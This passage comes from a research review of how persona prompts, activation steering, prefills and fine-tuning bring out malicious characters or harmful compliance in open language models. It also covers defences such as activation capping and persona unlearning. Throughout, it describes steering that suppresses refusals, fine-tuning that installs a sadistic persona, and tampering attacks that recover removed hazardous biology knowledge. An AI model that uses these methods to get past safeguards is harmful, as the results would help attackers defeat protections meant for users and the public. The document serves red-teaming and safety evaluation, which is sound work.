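Persona jailbreaks already produced harmful answers most of the time, and steering away from the Assistant raised the rate only slightly before the quality of the text fell. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate substantially, mostly by making the models give harmless help rather than refuse. For example, Llama recommended vandalism when playing an eco-extremist, but after steering it recommended boycotts.

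### Capping as a defence

A company that runs its own model can use the same mechanism for protection. Constant steering towards the Assistant would change every reply, including those that need no correction. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed, changes the state only when it moves too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of the state along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed for that component. If τ is 10 and the component is 4, the formula adds 6v, which raises the component to 10. If the component is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

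Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average value for the default Assistant and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse overall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose this setting because it did best of the many they tried on these same jailbreaks and tests, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. Even after a 60% cut, the jailbreaks would still work between 26% and 35% of the time.

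Lu and colleagues also replayed, with the cap, the conversations in which models had encouraged delusions or isolation. This time the models hedged about their own consciousness and suggested that users talk to other people. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives. Capping affected the character's behavior more than the model's willingness to play it. Capping does not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it can leave out the cap.

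### Steering combined with a malicious persona

The effect of steering can depend heavily on the prompt that accompanies it. The clearest example comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which made its vector in a different way. The researchers derived a preference value for each task from Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks, and trained a linear formula to predict that value from the internal state x at the end of the user's message:

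predicted value = w · x + b.

The list of coefficients w then served as the steering vector. It came entirely from the default Assistant's choices, with no persona prompt.

In one test, the researchers added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Gemma then chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they swapped the addition and subtraction. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The Assistant's vector also controlled the choices of six prompted personas, including an evil one whose preferences opposed the Assistant's. On average across the six, the share choosing a given task moved from about 5% to about 95%.

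The researchers then applied the vector to whole answers and counted how often the model complied with harmful requests. With the evil persona prompt, it complied with 0% of them without steering and 95% at one steering strength. The same strength under the default Assistant gave only 45%. If the prompt and the vector had worked independently, combining them would also have given about 45%, because the prompt alone produced no compliance.

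An example from the study suggests how a persona prompt and steering combine. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model declined to play the sadist and wrote about connection and growth. The steered model answered as the sadist and spoke with relish about betrayal. The researchers conclude that the steering vector suppressed the refusal, which let the model adopt the persona in the prompt.

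A blind judge also rated how evil the answers were, on a scale that starts at 1. On questions the model had no reason to refuse, steering raised the evil persona's score from 3.14 to 4.9, while the steered Assistant stayed at about 1.02 at every steering strength. So at the strength that gave 45% compliance, the Assistant answered many harmful requests without becoming cruel. An attack success rate would count those answers as successes, but they are not evidence of a malicious character.

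The vector seems to do more than make the model obey its persona prompt more closely. When the researchers steered the evil persona towards helpful tasks, which its prompt told it to despise, it chose them. The vector also strongly affects the Assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following.

The 95% comes from one persona and one model, and the results did not carry over to a larger model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the formula predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering moved the model's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as hard barely helped. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken steering along a single direction. *LLM Persona Unlearning* reports a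 similar mismatch in Gemma-4-12B. One direction perfectly separated prompts that asked for invented facts from prompts that asked for honesty, but subtracting it lowered the judge's score for invented facts by only 1.5 points out of 100. A vector that reliably detects a trait may therefore do little to control it.

An attacker also can't steer the model as strongly as they like, because its answers become incoherent. In Gemma, at most 4% of the steered answers were incoherent at the strengths used for the main results, but 97% were incoherent at double the highest of those strengths.

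An attacker with the weights can also steer more precisely than one limited to prompts, because they can add the vector to a few chosen words. In one test, a chief financial officer asked for help with an email that tipped off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on the words that described the tip suppressed the ethical objection the model would otherwise have raised. Steering in the opposite direction on matched requests with no ethical problem made the model invent one 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered an unrelated passage of similar length.

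### Does training bring out a character or install one?

Further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the weights, so the character it produces needs neither a prompt nor a vector afterwards. The training might bring out a character the model already knew from pre-training, or it might teach the model a new one. The insecure-code result described in the first section is good evidence for the first possibility. The training data contained only code, so the wish to harm people must have come from what the model had learned earlier. If a trained character shows only the traits demonstrated in the examples, we can't tell from its behaviour alone which of the two happened.

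The study of base models tried to find out how early the traits appear. In OLMo-3-7B, the researchers could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. Evil, which is common in online text, reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The early vectors, which still worked on the finished chat model, were only loosely aligned with the final ones. (The cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.)

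Post-training mostly weakened the traits. The stage that trains on example conversations weakened only impoliteness, and the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, weakened evil and sycophancy. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar, except that evil vectors from most of its pre-training lost almost all their effect after post-training.

Lu and colleagues found the same continuity for the Assistant. They steered base models with the axis taken from the chat versions and had them complete sentences about their purpose. The steered models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text.

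These studies show that directions for single traits, such as evil, exist before post-training. They don't show that complete characters do, since a character combines many traits in a stable way.

One experiment with a fine-tuned sadist suggests that training can also add something new. The preference researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B in a single pass on 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic answers and the rest harmful medical and financial advice. The trained model picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused 4% of the time. Its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within about a point of the original model's.

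They then tested whether the Assistant and the sadist represented their preferences in the same way. Each formula accurately predicted the preferences of the persona it was trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The correlation was only −0.10 when the Assistant's formula was applied to the sadist, and 0.05 when the sadist's formula was applied to the Assistant. When formulas were applied from one prompted persona to another, the correlation was typically between 0.4 and 0.7. The researchers conclude that the training installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the Assistant's.

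This comparison has two weaknesses. The figures for prompted personas come from Gemma and those for the sadist from Qwen, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. The test also compares the trained sadist with the Assistant, but the more relevant comparison would be with the sadist that the original Qwen plays when prompted. A trained character could differ greatly from the Assistant and still match one the model learned in pre-training.

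The same researchers got the opposite result with characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Llama 3.1 8B. A formula trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did, and the improvement was largest for the misaligned character. Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller model, and the researchers suggest that larger models may keep different personas' preferences more separate.

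### Why a claim about trained characters needs a budget

With unlimited training, someone who holds the weights can overwrite all of them, and could in principle train a new model of the same design from scratch on any text. Under the definition in the first section, if B has no limit, R(A, B, p) therefore contains every character that a model of that design can play. The original developer's safety training makes no difference to that set.

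A claim at this access level therefore has to state how many training steps, how many examples and how much computation the attacker may use. Sturgeon and colleagues deepened their historical characters with 300 examples, training the sadist took 1,485, and Maiya and colleagues used more than 12,000 texts per character. If a developer shows that no malicious character appears after training on 50 examples, one could still appear after 1,500. The small effect on the sadist's test scores suggests that an attacker who can train on about 1,500 examples doesn't have to give up much of the model's ability.

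The content of the examples matters as well as their number. As with a prefill, the attacker may supply part of the character, and examples that spell out every trait may contribute more to it than the original weights do. A tester could estimate how much came from the original weights by giving the same training to a second model known to lack the character. If the first model takes on the character after 50 steps and the second needs 5,000, most of the character was probably there already. If both need 5,000, the training installed it in both.

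### Can a character be removed?

*LLM Persona Unlearning* aims to change a model's weights so that a character is hard to elicit. It calls a persona ε-inaccessible if the expected score for the persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε for every system prompt that asks for it and every question where it could appear. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an answer scores τ or higher is then at most ε/τ. If ε is 0.05, the chance that an answer scores 0.5 or more is at most 10%.

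The definition covers every possible prompt but no other kind of access, so a persona could meet it and still return under steering or after further training. No finite test can try every prompt, so none can show that a persona meets the definition. The researchers tested each persona on 250 combinations of new questions and new instructions.

Their method, PACE, starts from the usual difference between in-character and opposite answers. It then trains the model to change its internal state just before a reply begins. Let s(t) be the component of that state along the persona's vector when the system prompt asks for the persona, and s(c) the component in the original model when the prompt asks for the opposite. For each question, training reduces

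max(0, s(t) − s(c) + m),

where m is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once the persona prompt produces a state at least m below that of the opposite prompt. A second term keeps the rest of the state close to that of the opposite persona, so that the model still gives a sensible answer. Both terms matter. In one test, on a scale where 100 means that a judge found no trace of the persona, the full method scored 59.2, the first term alone 18.3 and the second alone 14.9.

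PACE used 400 pairs of answers and 75 training updates for each persona. The table gives scores on the same scale before and after this training, both with a system prompt that asked for the persona.

| Model | Sycophantic | Hallucinating | Impolite | Apathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 → 100 | 13.1 → 93.6 | 3.7 → 100 | 41.2 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 0 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 |
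| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 7.9 → 75.5 | 0 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 |

The cost was a loss of up to 5.7 points on a combined score from four tests of general ability.

Older unlearning methods, designed to delete particular facts or texts, did much worse in a short trial on the impolite persona. One made the model reproduce far less of its earlier impolite answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was still rude in different words. Two others damaged the model so badly that the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of the 250 answers, so their high scores of 73.7 and 75.0 don't show that they worked.

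PACE also left some characters partly reachable. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a second language model had five attempts at rewording each of 50 questions, and the researchers kept the answer that showed the persona most strongly. On a scale where 100 means no trace of the persona, the score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. It stayed at 100 for impoliteness, 99 for apathy and 91.5 for evil. A score of 75.5 could mean that about a quarter of the questions brought out full sycophancy and the rest none, or that every answer showed a faint trace. The first case would be much better for an attacker. The scores may also overstate PACE's resistance, because five attempts is few and the attacking model got no feedback from a judge on how well it was doing.

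Some of the high score after unlearning the evil persona may come from the original safety training, because the model was already reluctant to play that persona. When the researchers built their training pairs for Llama, only 37.5% of the candidates for evil passed the filter, compared with at least 93% for each of the other four personas.

These robustness tests attack the model only through the prompt, as do the others in the paper's main results, which used longer conversations and translated prompts. To find out whether a character is gone or just hidden, a tester has to use the weights. The most direct method is to train the edited model on a few in-character examples and count how many it needs before the character returns. The same training on a model that never had the character gives a baseline. If the edited model relearns the character much faster, part of it survived the edit.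 Researchers call this a test of tamper resistance, because the attacker works directly against the protection.

There is reason to expect some of it to survive. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference researchers deleted the vector that had strongly controlled the model's choices. The model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of cases, whereas deleting a random direction changed 4% to 25% of its choices. The model evidently had other ways to reach the same decisions. PACE adjusts all the weights instead of deleting one direction, so it may affect some of those other ways. But it builds its target from a single vector at a single layer, and its training objective doesn't require the other ways to change.

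The timing of the traits also supports this. If evil forms in the first fraction of a percent of pre-training, an edit made at the end has to undo something that the rest of the model developed around. The researchers who traced the vectors therefore suggest intervening during pre-training, for instance by filtering the training text. A model trained on text without malicious characters would also provide the baseline that the relearning test needs. Filtering would be difficult, since the same researchers attribute the early appearance of evil to how common it is online. Even if filtering worked, someone with the weights and enough examples could still train the character in, so evaluators would have to measure the benefit by how many more examples the attacker needed.

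## Does a character reached through the weights show that a prompt could reach it?

A company that sells only chat access to its model can still steer the model in its own tests, and it may find a malicious character that way. Its customers can't steer the model, so the company needs to know whether some message or system prompt would bring out the same character.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that producing a character by steering is very weak evidence that a prompt could produce it, because no prompt can put the model into the internal state that steering produces. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that attacks on a model's internals are a useful guide to attacks through its prompts. These findings are compatible, because Mishra's concerns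 internal attacks that succeed, while Che's supports the inference that if an internal attack fails, prompts will probably fail too.

Mishra's experiments measure distances between internal states and how often a model avoids refusing. Che's experiments measure compliance with harmful requests and the recovery of biology knowledge. Neither set of experiments tracks a character across many unrelated questions.

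### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, because the vocabulary is finite. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one list of numbers, which is a point in a continuous space, so the prompts' points leave gaps between them. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the weights come from a suitable random draw, steering moves the model's state into one of these gaps with probability 1.

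The reason is easiest to see at the first token. Let r be the model's ordinary state there and v the steering vector. The steered state r + v matches the state r′ of some other prompt only if v equals r′ − r. There are finitely many possible r′, and each gives one such vector, so a v drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Later tokens are harder to analyse, because the earlier steered states also affect them.

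For the general case, Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). That paper shows that a transformer with smooth activation functions is a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around any setting of the weights. The squared distance between two internal states is then real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the weights almost surely misses. To prove that two states almost never coincide, it's therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which they differ. Nikolaou and colleagues used this method to show that two different prompts almost surely produce different states, a property called injectivity, and that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves it.

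Mishra and colleagues extend the method in three theorems. In the first, both the weights and the steering vector are random, and the steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state. But researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own states, so the vector depends on the same weights as the states it changes, which could conceivably produce a match. The second theorem rules this out for vectors made from two sets of at least two prompts each, provided the prompts vary in length and wording. In the third, an adversary can choose the vector so that the steered state matches some prompt's state at one token, but the two almost surely differ at the next token.

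The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. A state of 4,096 32-bit numbers can take at most about 10^39,457 values, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50,000 prompts of 10,000 tokens. Some of those prompts must therefore share a state at their last token, so injectivity can't hold exactly on such a machine. This doesn't show that any prompt reaches a particular steered state. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover rounding, but they saw the same experimental pattern in a model with weights rounded to four bits.

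### The inversion and in-context tests

No experiment can try every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues looked for matches in two ways. They used small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each, one that suppressed refusals and one that pushed the model towards an evil persona.

The first test used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from the internal states it produced. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states in all three models, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

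Mishra and colleagues then made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, even if it didn't match. In most cases, this returned the original prompt exactly, and the unsteered model answered it as usual. They conclude that steering shifts the states in a way that no other prompt reproduces. The result also shows that distance between states is a poor guide to behaviour. The steered state was closer to the original prompt's state than to any alternative, yet the steered model gave callous career advice where the ordinary model gave sensible tips.

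SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. The second test dropped this assumption by putting demonstrations before the request. The researchers collected harmful answers from the steered model and placed up to 64 of them, with their questions, before a new harmful question to the unsteered model. If demonstrations worked as steering does, adding more of them should have moved the unsteered model's internal states closer to the steered ones. In Llama, the states moved further away, even though 32 to 64 demonstrations often got past the model's refusals.

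The success of the demonstrations matters more to the question of reachability than the distances do. The researchers took answers that only a steered model would write, showed them to an unsteered model as text, and got it to stop refusing. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, which is a generous rule. One reply that passed answered a request for a hacking program by describing a social media programme promoting a secure network.

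In a smaller experiment, the researchers told the Llama model to copy the steered answer word for word. It did, but its internal states still differed from the steered ones. This supports the researchers' theorems, as they say. It also shows that a model can write exactly the same words from different internal states.

### Different states can produce the same character

The injectivity result applies to any two prompts, including two that mean the same thing. "Play a grumpy sailor" and "Act as a bad-tempered seaman" almost surely never put a model in the same internal state, yet both will probably produce much the same sailor. Requiring a prompt to match a character's exact internal state is too strict a test of whether a prompt can reach that character, because it wrongly implies that no prompt could bring out a character another prompt had already produced.

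To state the difference precisely, let f(s) be the internal state that prompt s produces, h the steered state, and J the character that a judge sees in the behaviour that follows a state. The theorems show that, almost surely,

f(s) ≠ h for every prompt s.

A character is out of reach of prompts only if

J(f(s)) ≠ J(h) for every prompt s,

and this doesn't follow, because J gives the same result for many different states.

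A prompt could also produce a state very close to h but not equal to it. A model's next-token probabilities change continuously with its internal state, so a state close enough to h leads to almost the same probabilities. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so they can't come arbitrarily close to every point, and how close they come to a given steered state has to be measured. Mishra and colleagues leave that question for later work.

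The paper's abstract limits the claim to a model's "internal behavior", but the caption of the first illustration extends it to steered behaviour in general. The theorems support only the narrower claim. Steering might still reach characters that prompts can't, but evidence for that has to come from what models write.

### A forced first token compared with steering

Mishra and colleagues provide some such evidence. They gave 572 harmful requests to seven models under three conditions. They sent the request alone, forced the first token of the reply (a one-token prefill), or steered the model against refusing. The table gives success rates in percent, where a success is again any reply without a stock refusal phrase.

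| Model | Plain request | Forced first token | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

In five of the seven models, forcing one token performed within seven percentage points of steering. According to the theorems, the steered states were as unreachable in those models as in the other two, but an attacker who wanted compliance didn't need to reach them.

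Results differed for the version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its internal states. The plain request and the forced token both failed on all 572 requests, while steering succeeded on 91%. If a tester had reported this model as unsafe for chat users because steering worked, the other two tests would not have supported the claim. Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with access to a model's internals doesn't imply success from outside, and that benchmarks should report the two separately.

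The 0% comes from two simple outside attacks, neither of which involved searching for a better prompt or opening, so it doesn't establish what a determined attacker could do. The 91% may be too high, because the scoring rule counts any output without a refusal phrase as a success, even gibberish from a steered model. The rule also seems loose on plain requests, where the 39.7% rate for Llama 3.1 8B looks high for a model trained to refuse.

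Even if both figures are accurate, they concern compliance, and steering can make a model comply without giving it a new character, as it did with Gemma.

### When a steering vector can copy a prompt

Prompts and steering can have identical effects on part of a model's computation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give conditions for this in a single attention head, one of the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token j a weight a(j) and reads some content c(j) from it. Its output is the weighted average

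o = Σ a(j)·c(j) / Σ a(j).

A prompt adds new tokens to both sums, while steering changes the weight and content of an existing token. Suppose the last token of a message has weight 3 and content 10, and a one-token prompt would add a token with weight 1 and content 2. Together they contribute 3 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 32, with a total weight of 4. If steering gives the last token weight 4 and content 8, it contributes 4 × 8 = 32 with the same weight of 4, so the head's output is the same.

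Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some direction in the model's internal states changes the token's weight without changing its content. Their proof holds the rest of the model's states fixed, and they don't claim that a whole model behaves identically under prompting and steering.

The vector is built for one state of the token that reads the context. It also matches exactly for a family of other states, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts and more steered tokens tend to make the match harder to keep. Zhu and Zhu measured these errors in the real attention computation of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found the same pattern.

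Their theorem is consistent with Mishra's. Mishra's theorems compare complete internal states, but a head's output is an average, so different inputs can give the same output. A vector that copies a chosen prompt is also tailored to that prompt, much like the adversary's vector in Mishra's third theorem.

The theorem does not show that a prompt could reach a character reached by steering, though. Zhu and Zhu start with a prompt and construct a steering vector that imitates it, but a tester who has steered a model into a malicious character needs a prompt that imitates a given vector. An attacker with the weights can choose any numbers for the vector, but a prompt has to use tokens from the vocabulary, and perhaps none has the required weight and content.

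### Brief steering

Zhu and Zhu's experiments bear more directly on the question. Their method, which they call prefix steering, applies a steering vector only for a short span beginning at the last token of the prompt. They tried spans of one and five tokens on four open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a math problem in each of two formats.

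Brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. For example, after the researchers steered one token towards refusal, a model opened with an apology and then refused without further steering. Brief steering also affected the format of final answers that followed long reasoning. A stronger push at one position can partly replace weaker pushes at several. If an attention head gives four steered tokens equal weight, steering only one of them requires about four times the strength under Zhu and Zhu's formula.

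The effect could persist because the changed internal states continue to influence later tokens, or because steering changes only the first words, which the model then continues as it would any other text. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the words cause the effect, an attacker who can prefill them could get the same result without access to the weights, but a prefill may not be enough if the internal states cause it.

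Prompting did better on sentiment, politeness and one of the two answer formats. Steering did better on refusals and the other format, which went against the models' usual way of presenting mathematics. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting may be less effective when a requested behaviour conflicts with what the model prefers. A malicious character conflicts strongly with post-training, which is a reason to expect steering to reach some characters that ordinary prompts don't. The evidence is weak because the comparison didn't include an attacker searching for the most effective prompt, and the safety steering made models refuse more often.

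### Fine-tuning as a guide to prompt attacks

Tests with prompts give only a lower bound on what prompts can elicit. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether attacks on a model's internals, which they call model tampering attacks, could show how the model would fare against prompts that nobody has tried yet. They borrowed the principle from engineering, where designers test structures under greater loads than they expect in use.

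Their main experiment used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Sixty-four came from eight training methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, with eight versions saved at different stages of each method. The other was a published model. The researchers attacked every version in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts, including some found by automatic search and one written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its internal numbers, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on a small set of texts.

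The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology for the most successful version from each method. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

| Removal method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
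| Random Misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Random Misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

The best prompt attack recovered 1 to 14 points, while the best tampering attack recovered 8 to 47. The version most resistant to tampering also wrote poorly, which makes its resistance less impressive.

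The versions that were more vulnerable to prompts also tended to be more vulnerable to four kinds of tampering: disturbing the vectors that represent the input tokens, disturbing a middle layer, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Che and colleagues report p-values near zero for these correlations but don't treat the p-values as formal tests, because versions from the same training run aren't independent.

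Fine-tuning on biology texts was less useful for ranking the models, but it rarely underestimated their vulnerability to the prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions.

The researchers tested the method on an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Team members affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked, but most of the team had no access to it. The correlations were weaker for this attack, although the results of deleting weights and of fine-tuning on unrelated text still correlated with its success. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded the attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

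Tampering results also improved forecasts for testers who already had results from some prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering attacks were included. Including them didn't consistently improve forecasts of average success.

### Why fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate

An attacker who fine-tunes a model doesn't have to find a prompt that gets around the safeguard. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. In these experiments, developing a fine-tuning attack took between one and 16 forward and backward passes through the model, while one of the automatic prompt searches took at least 5,120 forward passes.

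In one of the runs, a single training step on 64 texts from a collection of harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to have taught the models the missing facts again, and most of the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the weights. If fine-tuning had retaught the facts, the higher scores would not be evidence of what prompts might recover.

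Che and colleagues describe these estimates as conservative because they tend to exceed what prompts achieve, sometimes by a lot. For Representation Rerouting, a forecast based on tampering would be a score of 66%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%. Either the tampering figure greatly overstates what prompts can do, or the five methods missed much better prompts. We can't tell which from these data.

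The count of 64 out of 65 also makes the result look more certain than it is. All the versions come from one small model altered by eight methods, so a new method or a larger model might break the pattern. The tampering results were informative about new attacks on the same task, but they predicted little on a different task, a separate set of biology questions from the UK institute.

In a second experiment, Che and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests in nine more versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks in all eight models trained to refuse. The success of fine-tuning did not clearly correlate with the success of prompt attacks, but there were only nine models.

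They also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack by Haize Labs that works through a conversation of several turns. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but generally didn't exceed it, so the success of a short fine-tuning run doesn't set an upper limit on what prompts can do. Part of Cascade's advantage may come from having several turns in which to adapt, whereas the tampering attacks had one.

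One of the eight models trained to refuse was a latent adversarially trained Llama 3 8B from the research group whose method Mishra and colleagues cite for their own model. Che and colleagues report that attackers could jailbreak all the safety-tuned models, and that fine-tuning and Cascade were especially effective. This is a good reason not to read the two zeros for the model in Mishra's table as evidence that no prompt would break it, though it doesn't prove that a prompt alone would.

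In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about this work, Casper (2025) argues more broadly that fine-tuning has proved at least as good as any other way of bringing out any harmful capability a model has, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger. The result with Cascade is a partial exception.

### From recovered knowledge to characters

If an attacker with access to the weights truly cannot reach a character, then an attacker using only prompts on the same budget cannot reach it either. Testers' failed attempts don't prove that a character is out of reach, but Che's results suggest that a failed fine-tuning attack is decent evidence that single-turn prompts will fail too. Those results cover knowledge and compliance, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with characters.

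A comparison of prompting and fine-tuning should also test the fine-tuned model with a system prompt. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples might not make a model malicious by default, but the same model might still readily play a villain if prompted to. Testing it only without the prompt would make it look more resistant than it is.

A successful fine-tuning attack is weaker evidence that a prompt could have worked when the target is a character than when it is knowledge. A few dozen texts can't teach a model a large body of biology, so a model that shows such knowledge after training on them must already have had it. But longer training may create part of a character, as it perhaps did with the fine-tuned sadist. The more examples it takes to produce a character, the weaker the evidence that a prompt could have brought it out of the original model.

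A tester can extend Mishra's demonstration test to check whether text alone can produce a steered character. The tester would steer the model into the character, record its answers to some ordinary questions, and place them in the conversation history of an unsteered copy. A judge would then score the copy's answers to a few hundred new questions. If the copy stayed in character, anyone who could write the conversation history could reach that character without the weights. If it returned to the Assistant, the tester would still have to search for better prompts before concluding that the character depends on steering.

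## How much does each kind of access add when the same models are tested?

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two kinds of access each, on different models and with different scores. A rate of harmful answers from one model can't be compared with a character score from another, so these experiments don't show how much an attacker gains by moving to a more permissive interface. A few studies have tested several kinds of access on the same models, and comparing their results requires defining the gain.

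### Measuring the gain

Let A be an access level, x an affordance that A lacks, and C a fixed list of characters. The gain from x is the share of the list that an attacker can reach with x but not without it, at the same budget B and probability p:

G(x | A) = ( |R(A + x, B, p)| − |R(A, B, p)| ) / |C|,

where the bars count the characters in a set. The subtraction works because adding an affordance never shrinks the true reachable set. Testers measure found sets, which can shrink, so a published gain can be negative.

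How much each kind of access adds depends on what the attacker already has. The table gives an invented example with ten characters, numbered 1 to 10.

| Access (invented example) | Reachable characters |
|---|---|
| Chat | 1, 2 |
| Chat and system prompt | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Chat and prefill | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Chat, system prompt and prefill | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the attacker gets the system prompt first, it adds characters 3, 4 and 5, a gain of 30%, and the prefill then adds 6 and 7, a gain of 20%. If the attacker gets the prefill first, it adds 40% and the system prompt then adds only 10%. The total is 50% either way. Characters 4 and 5 can be reached with either kind of access, so they are counted under whichever comes first.

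Averaging over both orders gives the system prompt 20% and the prefill 30%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a team's winnings among its members. The amount of testing it requires grows quickly, because six affordances have 64 combinations and a tester would have to try every character on the list under each.

Some kinds of access have an effect only when combined with others. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, the evil persona prompt produced no compliance with harmful requests on its own, but it more than doubled compliance when the model was also steered. Testing the prompt and steering separately would have missed this effect.

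### Fifty behaviours with prompting and steering

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) comes closest to testing a list of characters. It covers 50 behaviours in five categories. The two categories of characters are persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates, and public figures, such as Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. The other three are personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and style rules such as double spacing.

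The researchers tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. For prompting, they put a short description of the persona before the question. For steering, they made each vector in the usual way at layer 15, using five prompts that asked for the behaviour and five that asked for its opposite or for neutral answers, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for the four categories with published figures.

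| Category | Prompting | Steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 69.4 | 71.3 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 88.7 | 67.1 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 | −37.7 |

Prompting brought out personality traits, archetypes and public figures about equally well, and did worst on misaligned behaviours. Steering matched prompting on traits and misaligned behaviours but did much worse on archetypes and public figures. It scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting on Marie Curie and the role of a doctor.

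Results within a category often differed widely from the average. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination and also did much better on power seeking and sycophancy, but in Llama it did worse than prompting on psychopathy. Among the style rules, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

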